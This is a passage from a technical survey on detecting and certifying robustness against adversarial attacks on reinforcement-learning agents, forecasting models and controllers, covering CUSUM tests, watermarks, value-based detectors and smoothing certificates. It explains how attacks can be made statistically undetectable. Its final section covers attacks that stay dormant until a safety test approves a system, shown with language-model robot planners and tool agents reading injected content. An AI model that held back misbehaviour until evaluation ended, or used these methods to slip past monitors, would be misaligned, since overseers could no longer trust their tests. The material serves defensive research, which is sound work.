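Any test turns the whole sequence into a single answer, alarm or no alarm, and this can't make the two explanations easier to tell apart. The divergence between the answers is therefore at most the divergence between the sequences, which for $n$ independent episodes is $n$ times the divergence for one:

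$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\;n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1).$$

With both errors at 1%, the left-hand side is $0.98\ln 99\approx4.50$. Dividing by 0.231 gives 19.5, so the operator needs at least 20 episodes, however clever the test. (The paper's own plot puts the divergence of this attack near 0.11. Logarithms to base 10 would give 0.10, so the plot may use different units.)

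An attacker who swaps the reports less often can do more damage before being detected. If they swap the reports in only 10% of episodes, the victim's average loss per episode falls from 1 to 0.1, but the divergence falls much further, to about 0.0024. The operator then needs at least 1,860 episodes to detect the attack, during which the victim loses about 186 in total, compared with about 20 under constant swapping.

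Wald's test assumes that the attack is either present from the start or absent throughout. Most attacks begin at some unknown moment after a long normal period, in which the score has drifted far below zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by never letting the score fall below zero:

$$g_t=\max\!\left(0,\;g_{t-1}+\ln\frac{P_1(o_t)}{P_0(o_t)}\right).$$

In *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) set the alarm threshold at $\ln A$, where $A$ is the desired average time between false alarms. For large $A$, the worst average delay before detection approaches $\ln A$ divided by the KL divergence of the attacked distribution from the normal one, which is also 0.231 in the two-state example. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 10,000 episodes, the test detects the swapping attack after about 40 episodes. Accepting only one in a million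 raises the delay to about 60.

Published false-alarm figures can measure different things. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability that the alarm sounds before the attack begins. Naha and colleagues prefer the average time between false alarms, because a plant may run for years before anyone attacks it.

### An attack that no test can detect

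The subtler attack on the same example falsifies the observation every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2, and it has a divergence of zero. The bound then gives $\alpha+\beta=1$ for every test. A test that raises an alarm in 3% of normal episodes also raises one in 3% of attacked episodes, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

Franzmeyer and colleagues report a return of 1/6 for the victim under this attack, the figure given earlier. If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one nothing, the return should be 1/3. The victim is always wrong in state 1 and right half the time in state 2, so it earns $\frac23\times\frac12=\frac13$. A return of 1/6 would need unequal rewards, for example 2 for the right action in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2. Either way, the undetectable attack harms the victim less than constant swapping, which reduces its return to zero.

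The attack is undetectable only if the victim sees nothing but the reports. With unit rewards, the attacked victim earns zero reward in two thirds of the episodes, which never happens without the attack, so a victim that also saw its true reward would detect the attack at the first zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the deployed victim has no reward signal independent of its observations.

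### Learned detectors and human observers

In larger systems, the operator does not know the attack's distribution and usually has no exact formula for the normal one, so a learned detector uses an anomaly score instead of the likelihood ratio. Franzmeyer and colleagues used a detector by Haider and colleagues (2023), which learns from unattacked runs how observations normally follow one another. They added a CUSUM rule and tuned it to raise false alarms in 3% of normal episodes.

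They then compared three attacks on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and making the robots Hopper and HalfCheetah run. The ordinary attack was Zhang and colleagues' learned attack. The "illusory" attack also tried to lower the victim's return, but had to keep observations close to what the victim normally sees. Both could change observations by at most 0.2. The perfect illusory attack had no such limit and showed the victim a false starting position, followed by motion that obeyed the normal physics. Each cell gives the share of episodes the detector flagged, followed by the victim's average return.

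| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%, −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%, 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%, 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%, 958 | 95.6%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

The detector flagged perfect attacks about as often as normal episodes, as the theory predicts. The perfect attacks did little harm in Hopper, but in CartPole they did almost as much harm as the ordinary attack. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the episodes under the illusory attack, fewer than in normal running. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, 100 normal episodes would pass without an alarm only about 4% of the time, so an operator who counted alarms over many episodes might notice an attack that the detector misses in each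 one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten students watched an introductory video of CartPole and the pendulum running normally, then watched 42 short clips, in random order within each task, and said whether each showed the same system as the introduction. They judged 34% of the unattacked clips to be different, compared with 32% under the illusory attack and 81% under the ordinary attack. The students therefore could not tell the illusory attack from normal running, but the test was hard. They rejected a third of the unattacked clips, and the CartPole clips lasted only ten frames. The published percentages fit nine participants better than ten.

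Other detectors check how the policy responds to an observation. Franzmeyer and colleagues describe one by Lin and colleagues (2017) that predicts the next image from earlier ones and the victim's action, then compares the actions the policy would choose on the predicted and received images. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists detectors that look for breaks in motion between frames. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* found that its attack often evaded two detectors in Pong, but that detection rates varied with the game, so results in one game may not carry over to another.

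Some detectors target backdoors, in which an attacker has trained the policy to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears, such as a pattern of pixels. *PolicyGuard* (2026) flags individual time steps using the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It doesn't need the policy's parameters or the rest of the episode. However, checking single observations can fail when the trigger is a sequence of events that each look normal. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) therefore searches for triggers by planning ahead through simulated moves, which also lets it handle backdoors triggered by another agent's behaviour.

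### Weather forecasts from altered measurements

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, found that a statistical test failed to detect their attack on GenCast, Google's AI weather model, even under the conditions most favorable to the test. GenCast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere at 65,160 points around the globe. Small changes to this estimate made it forecast storms, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming. Other changes removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 from the forecast or moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans.

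Estimates of the atmosphere always contain errors, so to avoid detection the attack only has to stay small compared with those errors. Imgrund and colleagues used a chi-square test, which checks whether the data vary more than they should. They assumed that the operator knows the normal amount of error exactly and that it never changes, neither of which is true in practice. The table shows how often the test detected three attacks, each just strong enough to produce a false extreme forecast. AdvDM and DP-Attacker are older methods, built for image generators and robot policies respectively.

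| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older attacks are easier to detect because they need larger changes to reach the same forecast. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence here, but their figures depend on the alarm threshold. A test for extra variation flags attacked data at least as often as clean data, so a detection rate of 0.20% implies false alarms on at most 0.20% of clean data. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms. The test also measures only total variation, so it doesn't use any pattern in the changes, which the attacker has chosen to push the forecast in one direction.

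Forecasters update their predictions continually, so an attacker has to keep altering the data until people act on the false forecast. Each update adds evidence, which may also help the operator detect the attack. But Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread smaller changes over a longer period, which might make them harder to find.

### Comparing rewards with expected values

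A reinforcement learning agent's own estimates of how much reward each action should bring can also provide evidence of an attack. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) uses these estimates to detect an attacker who sits between the agent and the plant it controls. The attacker first watches the plant to learn a model of how it behaves, then takes over the controls and feeds the agent states generated from that model. The plant therefore appears to be working normally while the attacker drives it towards failure.

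The agent doesn't know how the plant works, but it has learned an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the largest of these estimates in state $s$. After each step, the agent computes the gap between what it expected and what it got:

$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s') .$$

If the estimates were exact, the Bellman equation would make the average gap zero for each state-action pair. If they are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the average settles at no more than $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, because $\hat Q$ contributes an error of up to $\epsilon$ and $\gamma\hat V$ up to $\gamma\epsilon$. The agent therefore raises an alarm when any well-measured average exceeds this limit. Rani and Franceschetti call this method Bellman deviation detection.

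An attack shifts the average by the value drift

$$\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the attacker's model of the plant. Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the smallest size of this drift over all pairs of state and action. The agent's own errors may hide up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of the drift, and what remains must still exceed the alarm limit. Detection without false alarms is therefore guaranteed in the long run if

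$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon .$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the alarm limit is 0.095 and the drift must exceed 0.19. Suppose an action leads to a good outcome worth 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one worth 0. If the good outcome has probability 0.6 in the attacker's model, the drift is 0.2, just above 0.19. If the probability is 0.65, the drift is 0.15 and the guarantee no longer holds. The condition uses the smallest drift, so it is valid for any policy the agent follows. In practice, the alarm needs only one pair with a large enough drift, as long as the agent visits it often.

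Whether the agent can detect the attack depends on how much it has learned compared with the attacker. The attacker's model error and the agent's value error both shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. To keep its advantage over an attacker who has watched for $t_b$ steps, the agent must therefore train for a number of steps proportional to $t_b$. Rani and Franceschetti give the factor, up to a constant, as $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 for $\gamma=0.4$, the value in their experiments, and about 3,600 for $\gamma=0.9$. They also state that no detector can do better than this linear relationship, but their proof uses the condition for their own test, so it doesn't cover other kinds of detector.

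The experiments used a random walk over 11 positions, with the highest reward in the middle. An agent that had trained on five times as much data as the attacker detected the attack, and its largest average gap stayed below the limit when there was no attack. The experiments also ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. A straight line separated the combinations in which detection usually succeeded from those in which it usually failed, as the theory predicts.

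An attacker can also switch the attack on and off. If it is active for a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the average drift shrinks by that factor and the condition becomes $\nu\,\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. In the example above, an attack that is active a quarter of the time is certain to be caught only if its drift exceeds 0.76. Starting late also lowers the average drift, because the average includes all the earlier normal steps. The guarantee still holds eventually, but detection takes longer. Suppose the agent's values are accurate, its alarm limit is 0.095 and the drift is 0.38. If the attack starts after 9,000 normal visits to a pair, the average takes another 3,000 visits to reach the limit. CUSUM avoids this delay because it discards evidence of normality.

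Some false observations produce no drift. In the random walk, positions equally far left and right of the middle have the same value. Suppose the attacker's model is accurate, except that it reports each position on the left as the matching one on the right. The expected value after every action stays the same, so the Bellman test detects nothing. Counting positions would reveal the attack, because the agent never sees the left half. An operator should therefore check how often states follow one another as well as their values.

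The method also requires that the agent learned its values from clean data and that each reward matches the reported transition. An attacker who knew these values and could change the rewards separately could add the drift to each reward and bring the average gap back to normal.

### Replayed readings and secret watermarks

An attacker who knows the plant perfectly produces no value drift, and one who replays genuine recordings doesn't need to know the plant. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how the Stuxnet worm recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings at Iran's uranium enrichment plant before each attack, then played them back in a loop while the centrifuges broke apart. An operator could have spotted the loop because noisy readings almost never repeat exactly, but an attacker with a long recording may never have to repeat it.

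Satchidanandan and Kumar's defence is to add small random changes to the control signal and keep them secret. True sensor readings show the plant's response to these changes, which they call a watermark, whereas a recording shows the response to old ones. Consider a plant with a single state, where $g_t$ is the normal control signal, $e_t$ the watermark and $w_{t+1}$ random noise:

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+b\,(g_t+e_t)+w_{t+1} .$$

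Without the watermark, an attacker who controls the sensor and knows the plant and the control rule can simulate this equation with fresh noise. The false readings then have exactly the right statistics, and no test can expose them. With the watermark, the controller runs two tests on the reported readings $z_t$. The first computes $z_{t+1}-az_t-bg_t-be_t$, which should leave only the noise. The second omits the $be_t$ term, so the result should contain both the noise and the watermark. If $b=1$, the noise has variance 1 and the watermark has variance 0.25, the tests give these variances.

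| Sensor's reports | Watermark subtracted | Watermark left in |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 1 | 1.25 |
| Simulation with normal noise | 1.25 | 1 |
| Simulation with extra noise | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Simulation with reduced noise | 1 | 0.75 |

Each of the last two simulations passes one test and fails the other. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a sensor can pass both tests in the long run only if the squared distortion of its reports, averaged over unlimited time, is zero. This holds even for a sensor that has access to the true state, because it can't separate the watermark from the noise. A short attack can still leave that average at zero, and may be enough to destroy a machine.

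Stronger watermarks speed up detection but disturb the plant more. In the example, a watermark of variance 0.25 increases the plant's mean squared fluctuation by 25%, and the simulation with normal noise has a divergence of 0.125 per step. By Naha and colleagues' formula, the controller detects the simulation after about 74 steps if it accepts one false alarm in 10,000 steps. Raising the variance to 1 cuts the delay to about 18 steps but doubles the mean squared fluctuation compared with using no watermark.

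Several papers try to ease this trade-off or extend the method. Naha and colleagues choose the watermark that gives the fastest detection for a fixed increase in control cost. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* limits how often the controller adds a watermark before an attack. *DynaMark* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength to the detector's current confidence. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, handle linear plants whose parameters the operator has to learn while the plant is running. Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems*, adapt the tests so that a gust of wind against a self-driving car doesn't look like a sensor attack.

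The watermark works only while it stays secret. An attacker who can read the commands that reach the motors can include the watermark in the simulation, and Rani and Franceschetti's attacker, who takes over the controls, may be able to. Satchidanandan and Kumar also assume that the attacker does not control the actuators, which carry out the commands. *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems* (2023) studies watermarks for attackers who do. It also cites an earlier watermarking method for finite MDPs with proved limits on false alarms and detection delay.

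Franzmeyer and colleagues' perfect attacks have a similar weakness. The attacker computes each false observation from the victim's last action, so a secret random change to that action should cause a mismatch between the false motion and the expected motion.

In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) applied watermarks to a robot with a camera. No simple equation predicts how an image responds to a control signal, so they compressed each image to 64 numbers and trained a network to predict how those numbers change. In simulation, a robot arm had to reach a target while avoiding a moving human arm, and the attacker replaced the live camera images with recorded ones. The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none without it. But the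 watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 normal runs, compared with none without it.

### After an alarm

An alarm's value depends on how the system responds to it. In Parameshwaran and colleagues' tests, a supervisor took over when the detector's confidence in an attack stayed above 90%. It brought the robot arm to a smooth stop using joint measurements that the attacker couldn't alter. Under replay, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without the supervisor and in none with it. Two of the 30 stops came before the attack had begun, and the tests didn't cover what happens if the person keeps moving towards the stopped robot.

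Stopping the robot after an alarm is reasonable if attacks are common or false alarms do little harm. If 20% of normal runs raise a false alarm and one run in 1,000 is attacked, the robot would stop about 200 times for every real attack. Operators would soon ignore the alarm or switch it off. A milder first response, such as slowing down while a second check runs, makes frequent false alarms easier to tolerate. It also limits the disruption an attacker can cause by triggering alarms on purpose.

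Satchidanandan and Kumar disconnect a sensor once it fails their tests. This is safe for a plant that is stable without feedback, but a drone in flight needs to know its position. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that some real systems may have no safe fallback.

A second source of information can help confirm an alarm, but disagreement between the two does not prove an attack. Imgrund and colleagues considered checking GenCast's extreme forecasts against traditional physics-based models. GenCast often predicts extreme weather earlier and more accurately than these models, so a conflict might only mean that the physics-based model is slower or less accurate. Checking only the extreme forecasts would also miss an attack that hides a storm. The researchers recommend that safety-critical users rely on trusted data sources, even if this makes forecasts less accurate.

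A system that learns while in use will also have stored false records between the start of the attack and the alarm. An operator who uses CUSUM can estimate when the attack began from the last time the score was zero. A news site could then set aside every record since that time and switch to recommendations that ignore the suspect profiles. If it has kept the individual rows, it can subtract the ones it set aside from LinUCB's sums, though this removes some genuine clicks along with the false ones.

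## Bounding a policy's return under attack

Before deploying a defended policy, an operator needs to know how much damage an attack could still do. In a small environment, solving the attacker's MDP gives the worst-case return exactly. In a larger one, the operator can only bound it from above by running attacks and from below with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can push the return below a certain value.

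Suppose a robot's average return is 100 without an attack, the strongest attack tried so far lowers it to 60, and a certificate guarantees at least 20. The worst-case average return is then between 20 and 60. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower bound.

### How a weak attack makes a policy look robust

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a benchmark that combines attacks and defences automatically. They tested six agents, trained with three algorithms to land a simulated spacecraft or drive on a highway. They ran each agent under one of three attacks or none, with one of seven defences or none, and tested each combination, for a total of 192 configurations. The score is roughly the average return over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without an attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss.

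The lander trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, scored 0.967 under an attack that takes a single gradient step, but 0.590 under one that takes ten smaller steps. Testing only the single-step attack would have made this policy look almost immune. For the lander trained with DQN, however, the single-step attack did more damage, with a score of 0.793 compared with 0.848 under the ten-step attack.

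Some high scores did not come from robustness. The lander trained with PPO scored up to 1.47 under attack because it had barely learned to land, and small changes to its observations sometimes helped. The highway agent trained with PPO scored 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, as a policy that ignores its observations would. The attacks on the SAC agents also had a different limit, which applied to the length of the whole change. A change of length 0.05 spread evenly over the highway task's 25 numbers alters each by only 0.01, whereas an attack on the DQN agent could alter each by 0.05.

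Several defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with older ones lowered the DQN lander's score under the single-step attack from 0.793 to −2.018. Averaging the last three observations raised the SAC lander's score under the ten-step attack from 0.590 to 0.752, but cut the SAC highway agent's from 1.004 to 0.530. These tests also favour the defences, because the attacks compute their changes from the policy without accounting for the defence.

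### Attacks inside a world model

*ARB4WM* includes attacks that take the defence into account. It attacks four agents of the Dreamer family, which use a world model to choose actions from images. A world model is a network that compresses each image into an internal state, carries that state from step to step, and predicts how it will change.

Each of the benchmark's attacks has one of five aims: to shift the agent's choice of action, make it more random, lower the agent's estimate of future reward, distort its internal state, or make that state disagree with the world model's prediction. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, lowering the reward estimate did the most damage in 32 and making actions more random in 28. Shifting the action was the strongest attack in only 12, so testing that aim alone would have missed the strongest attack in the other 68. The two attacks on the world model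 were strongest in four each. Most of the worst failures therefore came through parts that agents without a world model often have too.

Random noise was again a poor test of robustness. On ten control tasks, the original Dreamer agent scored 0.804 under noise and 0.402 under the attack on its predictions, although that attack was rarely the strongest. The next table shows how the attack's timing changed its effect on this agent, averaged over four tasks.

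| Images attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.585 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 |
| Second half | 0.802 |
| Every second image | 0.803 |
| Every fourth image | 0.950 |
| Every sixth image | 0.963 |

*ARB4WM* attributes the greater harm of early attacks to false information that stays in the agent's internal state. But an agent without memory could show the same pattern, because early mistakes leave the robot in a bad position. The tests don't separate the two explanations.

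Compressing or filtering the images recovered part of the lost return when the attacker did not account for the defence, but less when the attacker optimised the changes to withstand it. Keeping the network secret may not help much either. On a reaching task, changes prepared on one agent left the other three with scores of about 0.24.

### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for finding a useful upper bound.

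1. Choose the permitted set and several budgets in advance. Include one budget so large that the attack ought to succeed. If the return hardly falls there, the attack is probably faulty or the policy ignores its observations.
2. Attack the policy and its defence together. If the defence is random, average the attacker's gradients over many draws. If it blocks gradients, approximate them.
3. Use several attacks, including one that targets value estimates and a learned attacker that plans over the whole episode. Train that attacker against the final version of the policy.
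4. Pick the strongest attack at each budget and run it again on new episodes. The lowest of many measured averages is partly low by chance.
5. Report the return at every budget, including zero, with and without the defence.

The number of episodes matters most for rare failures. Mohan and colleagues ran 120 episodes at each budget. If an attack causes a crash in 1% of episodes, 120 episodes have a 30% chance of containing no crash. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 episodes.

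*RoAd-RL* and *ARB4WM* both lack a learned attacker that plans ahead, so their agents' true worst-case returns may be much lower than the reported scores.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing, first developed for image classifiers, gives a lower bound on a policy's return under attack. With images, the defender classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common result. These noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the cloud moves but still overlaps heavily with the old one, so a classification that holds for most of the old cloud must hold for much of the new one.

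Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to whole episodes. Their policy adds fresh normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each observation. If an unattacked episode succeeds with probability at least $p$, then under attack

$$\Pr(\text{success})\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right),\qquad B^2=\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2,$$

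where $\delta_t$ is the attacker's change at step $t$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Individual actions may change under attack, since the bound concerns only the outcome of the episode.

The proof for images doesn't cover attacks over an episode, because it assumes that the attacker picks one change without seeing the noise. The policy's first action can reveal whether the noise pushed the first observation up or down, and the attacker can use that to choose the second change. Different parts of the distribution of noisy observations can then shift in different directions, instead of the whole distribution shifting together.

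Kumar and colleagues show that the attacker gains nothing by acting at random, then work backwards from the last step. Once everything before the final two steps is fixed, the worst effect of the remaining changes depends only on their combined length, not on how the attacker splits it between the steps. The attacker could therefore use the remaining budget one step earlier without weakening the worst case. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget into the first observation, where the proof for images applies. In a real game, attacking only the first observation may do little harm, but the bound from this case holds for every attack within the budget.

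### A certificate with numbers

Suppose a robot performs a task of 100 steps with noise of $\sigma=0.2$ and succeeds in 9,000 of 10,000 unattacked runs. The true success rate might be slightly lower than 90%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives with 95% confidence

$$p\ge0.9-\sqrt{\frac{\ln20}{2\times10{,}000}}\approx0.888 .$$

For a total budget of $B=0.2$, the guaranteed success rate is $\Phi(1.215-1)\approx0.585$.

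| Total budget $B$ | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% |
| 0.1 | 76.3% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% |
| 0.4 | 21.6% |

If the tester had run only 100 episodes with 90 successes, the guarantee at $B=0.2$ would be 41%. Adding noise reduces $B/\sigma$ but makes the task harder, so doubling the noise to 0.4 would improve the guarantee at $B=0.2$ only if $p$ stayed above 76%.

The budget covers the whole episode, which makes long tasks difficult to certify. A total of 0.2 allows a change of length 0.02 at each of 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, changes of the same length require a budget of $B=0.63$, and the guarantee falls to 2.6% even if the robot's success rate without an attack stays the same. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to full games of Pong, so their main test ended each game after one point.

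They also tested Freeway, pole balancing, and a car that must climb a hill, using 10,000 episodes for each certificate. When the score could take many values, they applied the theorem to the chance of scoring above each value and added up the results. In Pong and pole balancing, the smoothed policy's guaranteed return exceeded the ordinary policy's return under an actual attack.

Under attack, the smoothed policies earned much more than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were too low or the attacks too weak. However, they constructed a one-step game in which an attack lowers the success rate to exactly the bound, which shows that no better formula works for every environment. A tighter certificate therefore has to use knowledge of the particular environment.

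The policies chose actions from several recent observations. The proof holds for such policies if the attacker changes each observation only once, when it arrives. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who can later rewrite the stored observations.

### Certifying actions one at a time

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar bound for percentiles of the return. If the attacker can make a change of length $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the total budget is $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. When this equals $\sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the unattacked returns. The proof treats the attacker's changes as fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem extends the same formula to attackers who adapt.

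Another method in *CROP* certifies each action separately. It averages the estimated value of every action over many noisy copies of the observation, then picks the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No change shorter than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right)$$

can alter the choice. With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, this radius is about 0.029. If the second-best action were worth 0.79, the radius would be only 0.002. The guarantee holds for every change within the radius, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker adapts.

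For larger changes, the method lists the actions that the attacker might trigger and follows each one. In an environment without randomness, this produces a tree of all the episodes the attacker could cause, and the lowest return in the tree is a certified lower bound on the policy's return. The tree grows quickly, reaching about a million branches if the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps.

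Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods. On Freeway, policies trained with RADIAL had the highest certificates. For the most robust policies, the certificate equalled the return under a gradient attack over a wide range of budgets. The certificate is a lower bound on the worst-case return and the attack gives an upper bound, so at those budgets the worst-case return is known exactly. On Pong, the tree search gave useful guarantees only for small budgets. Some policies with the same return under attack had very different certificates, so attack results alone would not have revealed how much their guarantees differed.

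### Certificates that account for risk

A guarantee on the average return can hide rare disasters. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) certifies the average by solving an optimisation problem for its lowest possible value. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapted this method in September 2026 to a score that penalises variable returns:

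$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right],\qquad\beta<0,$$

where $R$ is the return of an episode. A policy that always earns 1 has a score of 1. One that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability has the same average but scores only 0.72 at $\beta=-0.6$.

Risk-averse training generally gave higher certificates on the spacecraft landing task, pole balancing and a machine maintenance problem, with noise of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The certificates improved especially at large attack budgets, and even when they were for the ordinary average return. Too much risk aversion lowered them again because the policies became overcautious.

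The maintenance problem shows why moderate caution helps. Suppose wear runs from 0 to 10 and a normal policy repairs the machine when the reading reaches 7. If an attacker changes a reading of 8 to 6, this policy skips the repair. A more cautious policy with a threshold of 5 repairs the machine at either reading.

No one ran attacks on these policies, so it is unclear how close the certificates are to the true worst case. The landing task was tested with attack budgets up to 1, which is large compared with its noise of 0.05. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, an outcome with a 90% chance in unattacked runs has a guaranteed chance of only 0.3% at a budget of 0.2, so a strong guarantee isn't possible over most of the tested range.

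The derivation also assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. The paper's reason is that an early change affects everything after it, which doesn't rule out a worse attack later. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same limits for an attacker who spreads the budget over the episode, so the certificates probably hold without the assumption.

### Attackers who wait until testing ends

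Tests can also fail because the attacker waits until they are over. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies an evaluator who watches a series of runs, counts harmful events and approves the system if they seem rare enough. If the attacker stays inactive until approval, the evidence is exactly the same as for an unattacked system, so no statistical test can distinguish the two. The argument requires that the attacker can see when approval happens and keeps access afterwards, and that the evaluator never withdraws approval.

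Let $p_0$ be the normal rate of harmful events, $v$ the rate under attack and $H$ the number of unmonitored runs after approval. If the test approves unattacked systems with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the attacker can cause at least

$$H\,(v-p_0)(1-\gamma)$$

additional harmful events on average. With rates of 2% and 30%, a 95% chance of approval and 1,000 runs, this is 266 events. The number of test runs doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test can be very expensive, too. At the error rates Singh uses, ruling out an event rate of 46% when the normal rate is 45% takes about 22,900 runs on average.

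Smoothing certificates hold against an attacker who waits before attacking, because they apply to every attack within the budget, whenever it starts. They hold only if the attacker stays within that budget and the environment behaves as it did during the measurements.

Singh tested such attackers in RoCo, a simulation in which language models plan the movements of several robots. In 34 of 36 runs after a safety test had approved the system, the planners ordered the robots closer together than a set threshold. The experiment counted these orders rather than collisions. The test had approved the system after only three runs without such an order, because it was set to rule out rates of 88% or more. The experiment therefore demonstrates the attack but doesn't show how often a realistic safety test would approve such a system.

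A second experiment used simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for language-model agents that use tools. Singh continued each of 48 approved test histories twice, with and without false content in what the agent read. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the false content and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

Hiding the moment of approval may not stop the attacker. In another test, a language model controlled the attack and received only a hint that was right 80% of the time. On average, it estimated a 7% probability that testing had ended while testing was still under way, and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. But when Singh counted unresolved outcomes against this finding, the difference shrank to 0.28 and could have been due to chance.

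Singh recommends that evaluators keep monitoring after approval and stop the system if harmful events become too frequent. The proposed monitor compares the event count with what a range of higher event rates would produce, and shuts the system down permanently when the evidence is strong enough. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of stopping an unattacked system, the number of events above the normal rate is at most

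$$\sqrt{\frac H2\left(\ln\frac H\alpha+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1 .$$

With $p_0=0.02$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the limit is 106 events in 1,000 runs and about 1,160 in 100,000. Without monitoring, the attacker could cause 266 events in 1,000 runs and 26,600 in 100,000. The limit holds even if the attacker knows the monitor's rule and can read its current score.

In 48 deployments of 24 banking tasks each, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per deployment. Much of the reduction came from stopping the agent, which carried out an average of only 12.2 of the 24 tasks. Per task carried out, violations fell from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor raised no alarms in 48 deployments without an attack.

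An approval of a policy should state which tasks the tests covered and what monitoring will continue. The monitor needs a record of outcomes that the attacker can't falsify, and it can't undo harm that occurs before it raises an alarm. If even one harmful event would be unacceptable, the operator has to restrict what the attacker can reach.
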